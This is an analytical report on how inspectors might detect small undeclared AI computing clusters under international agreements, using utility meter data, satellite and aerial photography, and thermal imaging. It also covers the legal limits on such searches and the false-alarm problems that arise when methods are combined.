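The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had violated its duty of confidentiality. It ordered the utility to stop giving police customer information by zip code without an ongoing investigation. The court had explained in November 2025 that regular requests for whole areas, with no report or other evidence of a crime, do not amount to an investigation. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) says that each request led SMUD to query the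 data of all 650,000 customers. The court also rejected the utility's arguments that it owned the data and that customers had consented to the searches.

The court, however, denied all the claims against the city and rejected the argument that the program violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The city had cited a 1999 California decision that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity their home receives. But in a 2018 case about the city of Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that a public utility's collection of 15-minute data from homes was a search under the US Constitution, though a reasonable one because the city was not using it to prosecute anyone. The readings most useful for finding a cluster therefore have the strongest legal protection, at least in homes.

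Business customers generally have weaker privacy claims. The European Union's data-protection law does not cover companies, although it can cover someone who runs a business in their own name. A government that joined an AI agreement could also pass a law allowing inspectors to search commercial meter data. The Sacramento ruling would not necessarily prevent this, because it interprets one state's statute. Without such a law, a routine search of every business in a district would closely resemble the requests that the court rejected. Having the utility do the analysis would not by itself make the search legal. SMUD ran the pattern check itself and kept the detailed readings, but it broke the law by handing over the names, addresses and monthly totals.

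## What visible-light satellite and aerial images can recognize

Searching meter readings requires a utility's cooperation and, in many places, a law that permits it. Satellite imaging requires neither, and a government can photograph another country's buildings without asking. Researchers already use satellite images to find and measure the largest AI data centers, which have cooling plants, generators and substations of a size few other buildings need. A cluster of a hundred H100s in an existing building may add nothing visible except a few air-conditioning units.

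### Pixel size

Pixel size is the width of ground that one pixel of an image covers. A 10 m pixel covers 100 square metres and records one average colour for that area. At 30 cm, the same area fills about 1,100 pixels. An analyst may notice an object from a single pixel of unusual colour, but generally needs several pixels across the object to recognize it.

The table shows how many pixels wide some relevant objects would be. The office is an average American office, assumed to have a single floor. The container is the 100 kW computing module that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The tower fan comes from a Google data center, and the last two sizes are typical of commercial equipment.

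| Object | Width | At 10 m | At 50 cm | At 30 cm | At 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average office building | 40 m | 4 | 80 | 133 | 1,333 |
| Container with about 100 kW of computing | 12 m | 1.2 | 24 | 40 | 400 |
| Fan on a large cooling tower | 5.5 m | 0.6 | 11 | 18 | 183 |
| Rooftop unit or large condenser | 3 m | 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| Fan on a condenser or chiller | 0.8 m | 0.08 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 27 |

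Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m resolution, and commercial satellites sell images at 50 or 30 cm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst needs 50 cm or better to pick out a data center's main features, and better than 30 cm to see the small fans on an air-cooled chiller clearly. It gives the price of commercial images as roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one picture of a 100-square-kilometre city would cost $1,500, so a government could afford to photograph every roof.

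Much sharper pictures from orbit are difficult because light spreads out as it passes through a telescope's opening:

finest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror or lens

A satellite 500 km up needs a mirror 1.1 m wide to resolve 30 cm in green light (550 nm), and would need an 11 m mirror to resolve 3 cm. An aircraft 1 km up could resolve 3 cm with a lens a little over 2 cm wide.

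Software can do more with 10 m images than the table suggests if the target is large. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) finds warehouse halls fairly easy to detect at this resolution, although simpler methods can confuse their roofs with the surrounding paving. *Spatio-Temporal Detection of Photovoltaic Systems on Industrial Building Rooftops Using Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports accurate detection of solar panels on German industrial roofs, with more difficulty on smaller buildings. Solar panels can cover most of a roof, and they reflect short-wave infrared light distinctively. Two condensers, each measuring 3 by 2 metres and together about enough to cool a hundred H100s, would cover an eighth of one pixel.

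One recent test seems more promising for data centers, though it is weak evidence that a model could find one in a city. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-recognition models could sort satellite images with 10 m resolution into ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports, power plants and data centers. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6 percent for data centers, and scored higher only for airports and train stations. F1 combines the share of the model's data-center labels that were correct with the share of real data centers it labeled. Every image was a 600 m square centered on a known facility, and the model only had to choose among the ten kinds of infrastructure. The test included no offices, warehouses or supermarkets, which a model searching a city would have to distinguish from data centers.

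### How Epoch AI measures a large data center

Epoch AI's researchers usually collect leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then turn to images once they have a city or county to search. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by chance, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

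To confirm that a building is an AI data center, Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

A site with a hundred H100s would have few of the features that make a data center recognizable in visible-light images. It would have no substation of its own, few or no generators, and ordinary commercial cooling units.

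For a large site, the researchers then identify the type of cooling and estimate its capacity. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans (those at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 each), while a cooling tower has a few large ones. The researchers count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space of each unit where that helps. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these figures into a capacity per unit. Two formulas give the site's power:

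IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and the peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity.

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. An industry convention equates 3 gallons a minute with 4.396 kW of heat, so the permitted capacity is about 212 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate from the image.

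Permits, company statements and chip counts provide further checks. Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power of each building in Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The model's estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction because cooling capacity depends on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer. They were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But Epoch AI tuned the model using those reference values, so errors at new sites may be larger. A separate analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4.

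Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, too high to be realistic for a building that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

If the method worked equally well on a hundred H100s, a factor of 1.4 would give an estimate of 71 to 140 chips, and a factor of two would give 50 to 200. Even the wider range would show that the cluster exceeded the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft. However, the formula assumes that the cooling units serve computers. That is a safe assumption at a campus with a substation and rows of generators, but the same units on the roof of an ordinary office could be cooling people.

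Even some very large sites have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes an Indiana site with 1,037 MW of IT power, the most in its database, and no external cooling infrastructure. Its estimate draws on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and outside reporting as well as images. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

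### What 46 percent coverage means

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage had grown rapidly since the database's launch, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world total.

The 46 percent figure is a share of computing, and a few sites account for much of it, so it is not the chance that an inspector using the same method would find a given cluster. Epoch AI now lists 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. That average is about 1,200 times the IT power of a hundred H100s.

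Epoch AI also chose these sites mainly for their computing capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States. With some exceptions, it includes only sites that began or will begin operating in 2024 or later. Most of its leads come from public sources, which are much more likely to mention a billion-dollar campus than four racks in an office. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers under 100 MW, which is about 600 times the 166 kW that a hundred H100s draw at the meter.

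Adding a thousand clusters of 100 H100s each to Epoch AI's database would raise its coverage by less than one percentage point. Those clusters would contain 100,000 chips, while manufacturers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, and the total has grown since.

### A classifier that missed every small site

The most direct evidence on smaller data centers comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster. This is the only analysis behind the claim that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100s.

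Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A program that finds half of all data centers in this size range would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result rules out only detection rates above about 53 percent. The largest site the program missed was 3.2 MW, so detection might begin to work at 4 MW or only near 10 MW.

The results fit what is known about cooling equipment, since large cooling towers become economic only at 5 to 10 MW. All four sites were larger than the 100-chip cluster, and the two 0.5 MW sites had three times its power.

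These figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's account, which does not describe the program's training data or how it classified the images. It also does not report how many large sites the program found or how often it flagged ordinary buildings. The false positive rate matters most for a search, because even a rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 5,900 buildings that were not data centers in a scan of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States.

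Correctly detecting a data center would still not show what its computers do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. It adds that images may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and suggests cooling as the best clue. Cooling is a much weaker clue for a cluster of only a hundred H100s.

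### What repeated images show

A series of images can reveal more than a single one, because a large data center takes a year or more to build. The Federation of American Scientists followed one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square metres. A footprint that size covers about 1,000 pixels even in an image with 10 m resolution.

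An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at the site, before any official announcement of a data center there. Khazna announced on October 15 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 supports this, showing the site's perimeter and a dark line across the soil. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

The images also conflicted with Khazna's account of its progress. In April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

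The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which was already operating. Images show three substations, and the local utility had said that one would supply 150 MW. A newer substation was about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which roughly matched the utility's later announcement. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

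Repeated images also helped check compliance in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

Both investigations began with a known address and a site of at least 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding data centers from scratch. It also notes that smaller data centers in existing buildings may lack the features it relied on.

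Fitting a cluster into an existing building skips nearly all of the construction sequence, including clearing land, pouring foundations and putting up a steel frame. At a large site, images of the unfinished foundations may show where the rows of racks will go, but an existing building's roof hides the layout inside. Technicians can bring four racks through a door in a day. The only lasting change visible from above might be two or three new condensers, each about ten pixels wide at 30 cm resolution.

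Software could compare images from different years and list every roof with new equipment, but the list would be long. In the United States, 2.57 million commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units. If each building has only one unit and a unit lasts 20 years, about 130,000 buildings replace theirs in an average year. Careful comparison could separate replacements from additions, but restaurants, clinics and shops also add cooling when they move in or expand.

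A cluster in its own container would be easier to notice. The container would be absent from one image and present in the next, where it would be 40 pixels long at 30 cm per pixel. Recognizing it as a computing site would be harder, since businesses use similar containers for storage and generators.

### What aircraft and drones add

Aircraft and drones can take images with pixels a few centimetres wide. At 3 cm per pixel, a condenser fan is 27 pixels across, which is enough to measure its diameter and often to narrow down the model. An analyst could then estimate the building's cooling capacity more accurately and compare it with the floor area. For a small building, that comparison can distinguish one with a hundred H100s from an ordinary office, but not from a restaurant or a laboratory.

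Aircraft can also photograph buildings from the side. These oblique views show wall vents and condensers under overhangs, which an image from directly above may miss. They might also help with Amazon's standard data centers, whose cooling systems Epoch AI finds hard to analyse from overhead.

A city-wide survey at 3 cm per pixel is practical. At that resolution, an image 5,000 pixels wide covers a strip 150 metres across. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would photograph 5.4 square kilometres an hour and finish a city of 100 square kilometres in about 19 hours, or longer with the overlap that mapping requires. Parts of the United States already have commercial imagery this sharp. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used it to check whether known addresses belonged to very large data centers. That worked because such sites have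 standard designs and stand together on campuses. A small cluster in a former shop or office has no standard design to look for.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply much the same limits to aerial and satellite images because both show only the outside of a building. Aircraft also need permission to enter a country's airspace, which its government can refuse. Inspectors invited in under a treaty could survey whole districts from the air, but a foreign government acting alone would usually have to rely on satellites. Baker and colleagues expect both kinds of image to help most when inspectors can visit the sites that look suspicious.

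Neither satellite nor aerial images show how hard the equipment is working. The number of condensers indicates the maximum heat they could remove, and a unit that runs only in office hours looks the same in a daytime photograph as one that also runs all night.

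## What thermal imaging can measure, and where it fails

A thermal camera can often show whether a cooling unit is running, even at night, which an ordinary photograph can't. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite could probably detect the cooling equipment of a hundred H100s on a clear night, but the equipment would look like any other running air conditioner. In free satellite images, which have much larger pixels, the cluster's heat would be indistinguishable from the normal temperature differences between roofs.

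### Radiation, emissivity and noise

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a thermal sensor measures how much of it arrives. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and its emissivity:

radiation per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero, so 290 K is 17 °C. Emissivity is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a perfect emitter's radiation that a surface gives off at the same temperature. A perfect emitter at 290 K gives off about 400 watts per square metre, and each extra kelvin adds about 5.5 watts.

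Concrete, soil and most roofing materials have an emissivity above 0.9, while bare metal can be below 0.3, so a metal roof looks colder than it is. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* includes night images taken from an aircraft at 2,400 metres to test a camera meant for satellites. Several buildings near the docks at Birkenhead, England, appear dark, probably because they have metal roofs. Even lowering a roof's emissivity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts its radiation by 20 watts per square metre, as much as cooling it by 3.6 K would, although reflected radiation from the sky offsets part of the loss. *HeatMat* (2026) attributes differences between its simulated temperatures for a district of Detroit and a satellite's to missing corrections, including one for emissivity.

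A thermal sensor detects only the heat that a building radiates, which can be a small fraction of its total heat output. A condenser's fans carry away nearly all its heat in warm air, which gives off little radiation at the wavelengths these sensors use. If the 100-chip cluster's outdoor units had 20 square metres of surface 10 K warmer than the surroundings, the extra radiation would be about 1.1 kW, less than 1 percent of the 166 kW leaving the site.

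Surface temperature also depends on airflow, so an analyst can't just scale up from that 1 percent. Doubling the airflow halves how much the air warms, so two sites that shed the same heat could differ by a factor of two in how warm their equipment looks.

Pixel mixing further weakens the signal from a small object. Each pixel's reading averages everything inside it, so an object 10 K warmer than its surroundings that fills a tenth of the pixel raises the reading by about 1 K. The sensor also adds noise, so readings of identical surfaces vary randomly.

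### Thermal satellites in 2026

Thermal images from orbit are much coarser than photographs because infrared light has a longer wavelength and spreads out more as it passes through a telescope. The sharpest commercial thermal satellites use wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres, about eight times that of green light. A satellite 500 km up would need a mirror more than 5 metres wide to resolve 50 cm at that wavelength.

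| Satellite or instrument | Pixel size | Noise | Revisit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | about 0.05 K | 16 days each, 8 days together |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | about 0.1 K | 1 to 5 days, at varying hours |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m straight down, 6.8 m at 45° | under 2 K | 1 day |
| Osiris (planned for 2027) | 25 m | unpublished | 1 day |

Landsat is an American government programme with free images, and ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The British company SatVu operates HotSat-2. The noise and angled pixel size listed for HotSat-2 in the table are those of its predecessor, HotSat-1, from the European Space Agency's page *About HotSat-1*. The two satellites have the same resolution and nearly the same orbit.

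HotSat-1 failed in December 2023 after six months of operation, leaving SatVu without a satellite until HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on June 29. SatVu (2026) planned a second launch that year and eventually wants eight satellites, but no second launch appears to have followed, so the world's sharpest commercial thermal imaging currently depends on one spacecraft.

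HotSat-2 has smaller pixels than Landsat but much more noise. Each pixel covers about 1/800 of the area of a Landsat pixel, so less radiation arrives from it. The satellite also uses a band that contains only about 1 percent of the radiation that ground at 290 K emits.

Coverage is another limit. HotSat-1 could take 200 scenes a day, each covering 16 square kilometres. If HotSat-2 has the same capacity, it would need about three months to image all the urban land in the United States once, even without clouds. Hydrosat (2026), which already has two thermal satellites in orbit, plans to cover far more ground with Osiris, whose images will be 160 to 340 km wide.

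### A hundred chips in a 100-metre pixel

A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the cluster's 166 kW averages 16.6 watts per square metre, about 4 percent of what the ground emits at 290 K. The resulting change in temperature depends on how easily the surfaces lose heat:

warming = heat per square metre ÷ heat-loss coefficient

The heat-transfer coefficient combines radiation with cooling by air moving over the surface. In a light wind, 20 watts per square metre per kelvin is a reasonable value. If all the cluster's heat went into roofs and ground, the pixel would warm by about 0.8 K. Most of the heat leaves in moving air, so a better guess is that a tenth of it warms surfaces, which gives 0.08 K. On a still night the coefficient might be half as large, which would double the warming.

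The table repeats the calculation for smaller pixels. The last column counts only the 20 square metres of condenser surface, at 10 K above its surroundings.

| Pixel size | Heat per square metre | If all the heat warms surfaces | If a tenth does | Condensers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 16.6 W | 0.8 K | 0.08 K | 0.02 K |
| 70 m | 34 W | 1.7 K | 0.17 K | 0.04 K |
| 25 m | 266 W | 13 K | 1.3 K | 0.3 K |

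Landsat's noise of 0.05 K is slightly below the 0.08 K signal, so the sensor itself is almost sensitive enough. But neighbouring roofs can differ by several kelvins because of their colour, material and insulation. Without earlier images for comparison, an inspector can't tell 0.08 K of server heat from the effect of a slightly darker roof.

A source has to release about 4 MW to stand out in a Landsat image, assuming that it must warm a pixel by 2 K and that a tenth of its heat warms surfaces. That is about 2,400 H100s on one hectare. The true limit could be lower on a uniform industrial estate and higher in a city centre, but it is unlikely to fall below one megawatt in a single image.

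Osiris could narrow this gap. Under the last two assumptions in the table, a 600-chip site would produce a signal of roughly 2 to 8 K in a 25-metre pixel. That would be enough to notice at night if the sensor's noise is low. The 100-chip cluster would still be hard to separate from its neighbours.

### The same cluster at 3.5 metres

A HotSat-2 pixel covers 12.25 square metres when the satellite looks straight down. Two condensers and the roof they warm around them might cover 20 square metres, the area of about 1.6 pixels. A pixel entirely within the warm area would read 10 K above its surroundings, well above the sensor's 2 K noise.

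The warm area rarely lines up with the pixels. If it falls evenly across four of them, each reads about 4 K warmer. At a 45-degree angle, where pixels are 6.8 metres wide, with the same split each pixel would read only 1.1 K warmer, which is below the noise.

The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes.

| Cluster | Warming of a 100 m pixel (a tenth of the heat) | Warm condenser area | 3.5 m pixels filled |
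|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 0.01 K | 3 m² | 0.3 |
| 100 H100s | 0.08 K | 20 m² | 1.6 |
| 256 H100s | 0.2 K | 51 m² | 4.2 |
| 600 H100s | 0.5 K | 120 m² | 9.8 |

Sixteen H100s, the lowest threshold in the draft treaties, would at best make a single pixel appear 2.6 K warmer, which is close to the satellite's limit of detection. An analyst who already knows which roof to examine should usually be able to detect a hundred chips.

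Searching a whole city is harder. One scene contains about 1.3 million pixels. If the noise is the full 2 K, about 29,000 of them will read at least 4 K too warm by chance. Requiring several adjacent warm pixels would remove most of these false alarms, but it would leave real warm objects such as kitchen exhausts, boiler flues, skylights and the air conditioners on other buildings.

A condenser's temperature rise depends on how much heat it moves and how much air its fans blow. Neither is specific to computing, so even a perfect thermal image would not show what the condenser is cooling.

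### Night, winter and repeated passes

Sunlight is the largest source of confusion by day. At noon it can deliver 1,000 watts to each square metre of roof, about 60 times the cluster's heat output averaged over a Landsat pixel. If one roof absorbs 10 percentage points more of that sunlight than its neighbour, it takes in an extra 100 watts per square metre and becomes about 5 K warmer, even if neither building contains servers.

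Imaging at night avoids direct sunlight, but surfaces still give off heat they absorbed during the day. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes images of Riyadh in which the roads are still warm after dark. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon on one side of its orbit, and so at about midnight on the other, according to the World Meteorological Organization's listing *Satellite*. Midnight is a useful time to look for a training cluster because its cooling is still running when most office air conditioners are off.

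Winter removes more of the look-alikes but adds heating equipment. A gas-fired rooftop unit has a warm flue, which may be hard to tell from a warm condenser at 3.5 metres per pixel. Heat pumps are easier to rule out because their outdoor coils are cold. The look-alikes that remain are much the same as those left after a search of meter readings.

Averaging images reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of images. Sixteen images would cut HotSat-2's noise from 2 K to 0.5 K, which would make a 4 K signal easy to distinguish from that noise. With a pass every night and half the nights cloudy, collecting them would take about a month, though some would be taken at an angle and have larger pixels.

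None of the satellites here can measure ground temperature through cloud. Alfouly (2026), in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, explains that a thermal sensor over a cloud measures the temperature of the cloud top. Thin cloud is in some ways a bigger problem, because it lowers the reading without making it obviously wrong.

Repeated imaging helps much less with Landsat. Suppose the temperature difference between a building and its neighbours varies randomly by 1 K from one image to the next. Detecting a change of 0.08 K at twice the standard error would require at least 625 clear images. Two satellites that together pass every eight days, with half their images lost to cloud, would take about 27 years to collect them.

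### What thermal images of data centers show

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre resolution. The satellite HotSat-1 took the image, so it dates from 2023. It shows warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu could tell which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The company did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, notes that Rockdale is home to a Riot Platforms facility that draws 700 MW.

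The image is good evidence that thermal satellites can monitor a known site of that size, which draws about 4,200 times as much power as the 100-chip cluster. It is weaker evidence that they can identify what a site's computers are used for, because this site was a bitcoin mine, and the chillers and transformers at an AI data center would presumably look much the same.

SatVu's other published examples also show very large facilities. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents two oil refineries and a gas plant. One of the refineries, in Cuba, was visibly operating two days before the government announced that it had restarted. UP42's *SatVu*, a sales page, also has an image of a data center in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has its site.

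SatVu's claims for its data-center service go beyond what these images show. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors proof of when a data center starts operating and says the service works in any weather, but UP42's ordering terms for the same satellite include limits on cloud cover. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* quotes a SatVu executive who says the images let customers see roughly what is happening underneath a structure. The camera can't see through a roof, so this is true only in the sense that heat from inside can reach the equipment on top of it.

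Researchers using coarser satellites have reached conflicting results, even for data centers in general. A University of Cambridge team studied land temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers from 2004 to 2024. According to Fortune (2026), their preprint found an average rise of about 2 °C, a rise of up to 9 °C in some cases, and effects up to 10 km away. If this were right, a coarse thermal image might be enough to locate a data center.

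A peer-reviewed study in *Environmental Research Letters*, described in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), found almost the opposite. The researchers tracked 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal satellite images and compared them with control sites. The ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day after a data center opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the warming was minimal. The researchers calculated that temperature rises as large as the preprint's would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

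The Tokyo study is more convincing because it uses control sites, separates day from night and checks the energy balance. It covers hyperscale data centers, which usually draw tens of megawatts. A 50 MW site releases 300 times as much heat as a hundred H100s, so if sites like that barely warm the ground around them at night, the smaller cluster has no realistic chance of warming it measurably. The study concerns the surrounding land, however, so a sharper image might still show a hot chiller.

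A research poster from HAQAST, a NASA-backed programme, shows that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center appeared warmer than its surroundings in Landsat images from early 2022. The poster attributes the difference to heat from the servers, but it has no control site, and a dark roof in the sun could produce the same difference.

### The argument from steady temperature

Wasil et al. and Scher and Thiergart have suggested infrared imaging as a promising way to find undeclared data centers. This is reasonable for large sites, because few other buildings have as much warm cooling equipment. By the estimates above, a 100 MW data center would have about 12,000 square metres of it, enough to fill nearly a thousand HotSat-2 pixels or one whole Landsat pixel.

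The steady indoor conditions that servers need have little effect on the outer surface of a well-insulated roof, which is what a satellite measures. Through such a roof, a room 10 K warmer than the outdoors loses about 3 watts per square metre, which warms the outer surface by about 0.15 K. Sun, wind and the night sky change the temperature of the same surface by tens of kelvins in a day. This weakens part of the case for infrared, which is that data centers should have steadier temperatures than other buildings because they run day and night.

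The cooling equipment is a better place to look for steadiness. Its temperature follows the weather, so the analyst would have to track how far it stays above the air temperature. That difference should be roughly constant if the load and fan speed are. One satellite that passes at noon and midnight can't show that the difference holds all day, since an air conditioner that happened to be on at both times would look just as steady. SatVu's full constellation is supposed to offer up to 20 passes a day, which would make it possible to test this.

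Even then, the test would share the weaknesses of a search for flat electricity use. Steady heat output can help an analyst decide whether a large building with unexplained cooling equipment is a warehouse or a data center. For a cluster of a hundred H100s, it mostly distinguishes equipment that runs around the clock from equipment that runs during office hours, and an electricity meter does that more cheaply and accurately.

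### Aircraft, drones and handheld cameras

An ordinary thermal camera on a drone 100 metres up has pixels about 10 cm wide on the ground and noise of about 0.05 K. A 3 by 2 metre condenser fills 600 pixels, so an analyst could count the running fans and tell a condenser from a boiler flue. The cooling for sixteen H100s would be as easy to detect as any other small cooling load. A camera 640 pixels wide covers a strip 64 metres wide, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second would need about 43 hours to cover a city of 100 square kilometres once.

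A survey like this nearly solves the problem of detecting rooftop equipment. It would give inspectors a map of every outdoor unit running on a winter night, which no satellite can provide, but the map would not show where the accelerators are.

Handheld thermal cameras used from the pavement can show warm walls and vents that are invisible from above. They can't see through walls or ordinary window glass, which block the infrared they detect. A thermal image also can't give the equipment's heat output, but an inspector who can reach the equipment can calculate it with simpler tools, using an airflow meter to measure the flow and two thermometers to measure the temperature rise.

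The US Constitution limits the use of thermal cameras on homes. Federal agents in Oregon suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under electric lamps, and in January 1992 they scanned his home from a car across the street. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house and the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

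In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the thermal scan of Kyllo's home was a search and presumptively needed a warrant. The rule covers devices that are "not in general public use" and that reveal details of a home that could otherwise be learned only by going inside. The government had argued that the camera detected only heat leaving the outer surface. The majority accepted that the image was crude but did not want the protection of homes to depend on the quality of the technology at the time. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a court might have to decide whether they are now in general public use.

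Commercial buildings, where most clusters of a hundred chips would probably be, have weaker protection. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed a government agency to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and the *Kyllo* majority distinguished that case because it involved an industrial complex. A thermal survey of a business district might therefore be lawful even if the same survey of houses would not be, but a drone over a mixed neighbourhood would record both homes and businesses. Neither ruling limits a foreign government's satellite, although its images, at 3.5 metres per pixel, would reveal far less about a house than the agents' camera did in *Kyllo*.

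## What combined evidence can find, and what remains when signatures fail

Inspectors can combine methods. For example, a utility could list the buildings with flat electrical loads, and a drone could then check which of them have rooftop cooling running on a winter night. Each step shortens the list, but by much less than each method's accuracy suggests, because electricity meters and thermal cameras tend to confuse clusters with the same ordinary buildings. Sales records and reports from staff don't share this weakness, since they can lead to an address without any measurement of the building.

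### False alarms among a million buildings

Suppose a region has a million buildings, and ten of them hold undeclared clusters. Inspectors have a test that flags 90 percent of clusters (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of ordinary buildings (its false positive rate). The test flags nine clusters and about 10,000 ordinary buildings. A team that visits two buildings a day, 250 days a year, would need 20 years to check them all.

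Suppose the inspectors then apply a second, equally accurate test to the flagged buildings, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It flags 90 percent of the nine clusters and 1 percent of the 10,000 other buildings, leaving about eight clusters and 100 ordinary buildings. The same team could visit all of them in 54 working days, but would miss about one more cluster. If the inspectors instead visited every building that either test flagged, they would probably find all ten clusters, but they would also have to visit 19,900 ordinary buildings.

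The number of false alarms after two tests is:

false alarms = ordinary buildings × first test's false positive rate × share of those false alarms that the second test also flags

That last share is 1 percent only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5,000 of the million buildings are look-alikes, which each test flags 90 percent of the time, the same rate as for real clusters. Each test also flags the remaining buildings at random, often enough to bring its overall false positive rate to 1 percent.

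| Tests passed | Clusters left | Others left, independent errors | Others left, 5,000 shared look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 3,600 |

With shared look-alikes, the second test removes nearly all the random errors. The third removes about a tenth of the remaining look-alikes but also misses about a tenth of the remaining clusters. No number of such tests can bring the ratio below the 500 look-alikes per cluster that the region started with. The figure of 5,000 look-alikes is only an illustration, but it isn't high. Data centers and large cold stores make up about 3 percent of American commercial buildings, or 31,000 in a million, though many are too small to be mistaken for a cluster of a hundred H100s.

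Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and imagery as independent, so a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power, and vice versa. Instrument errors are independent, since cloud over a building has no effect on its meter, but false alarms from buildings that resemble clusters are less so. A cold store with a flat load also has condensers that run all night, so both methods will flag it for the same reason.

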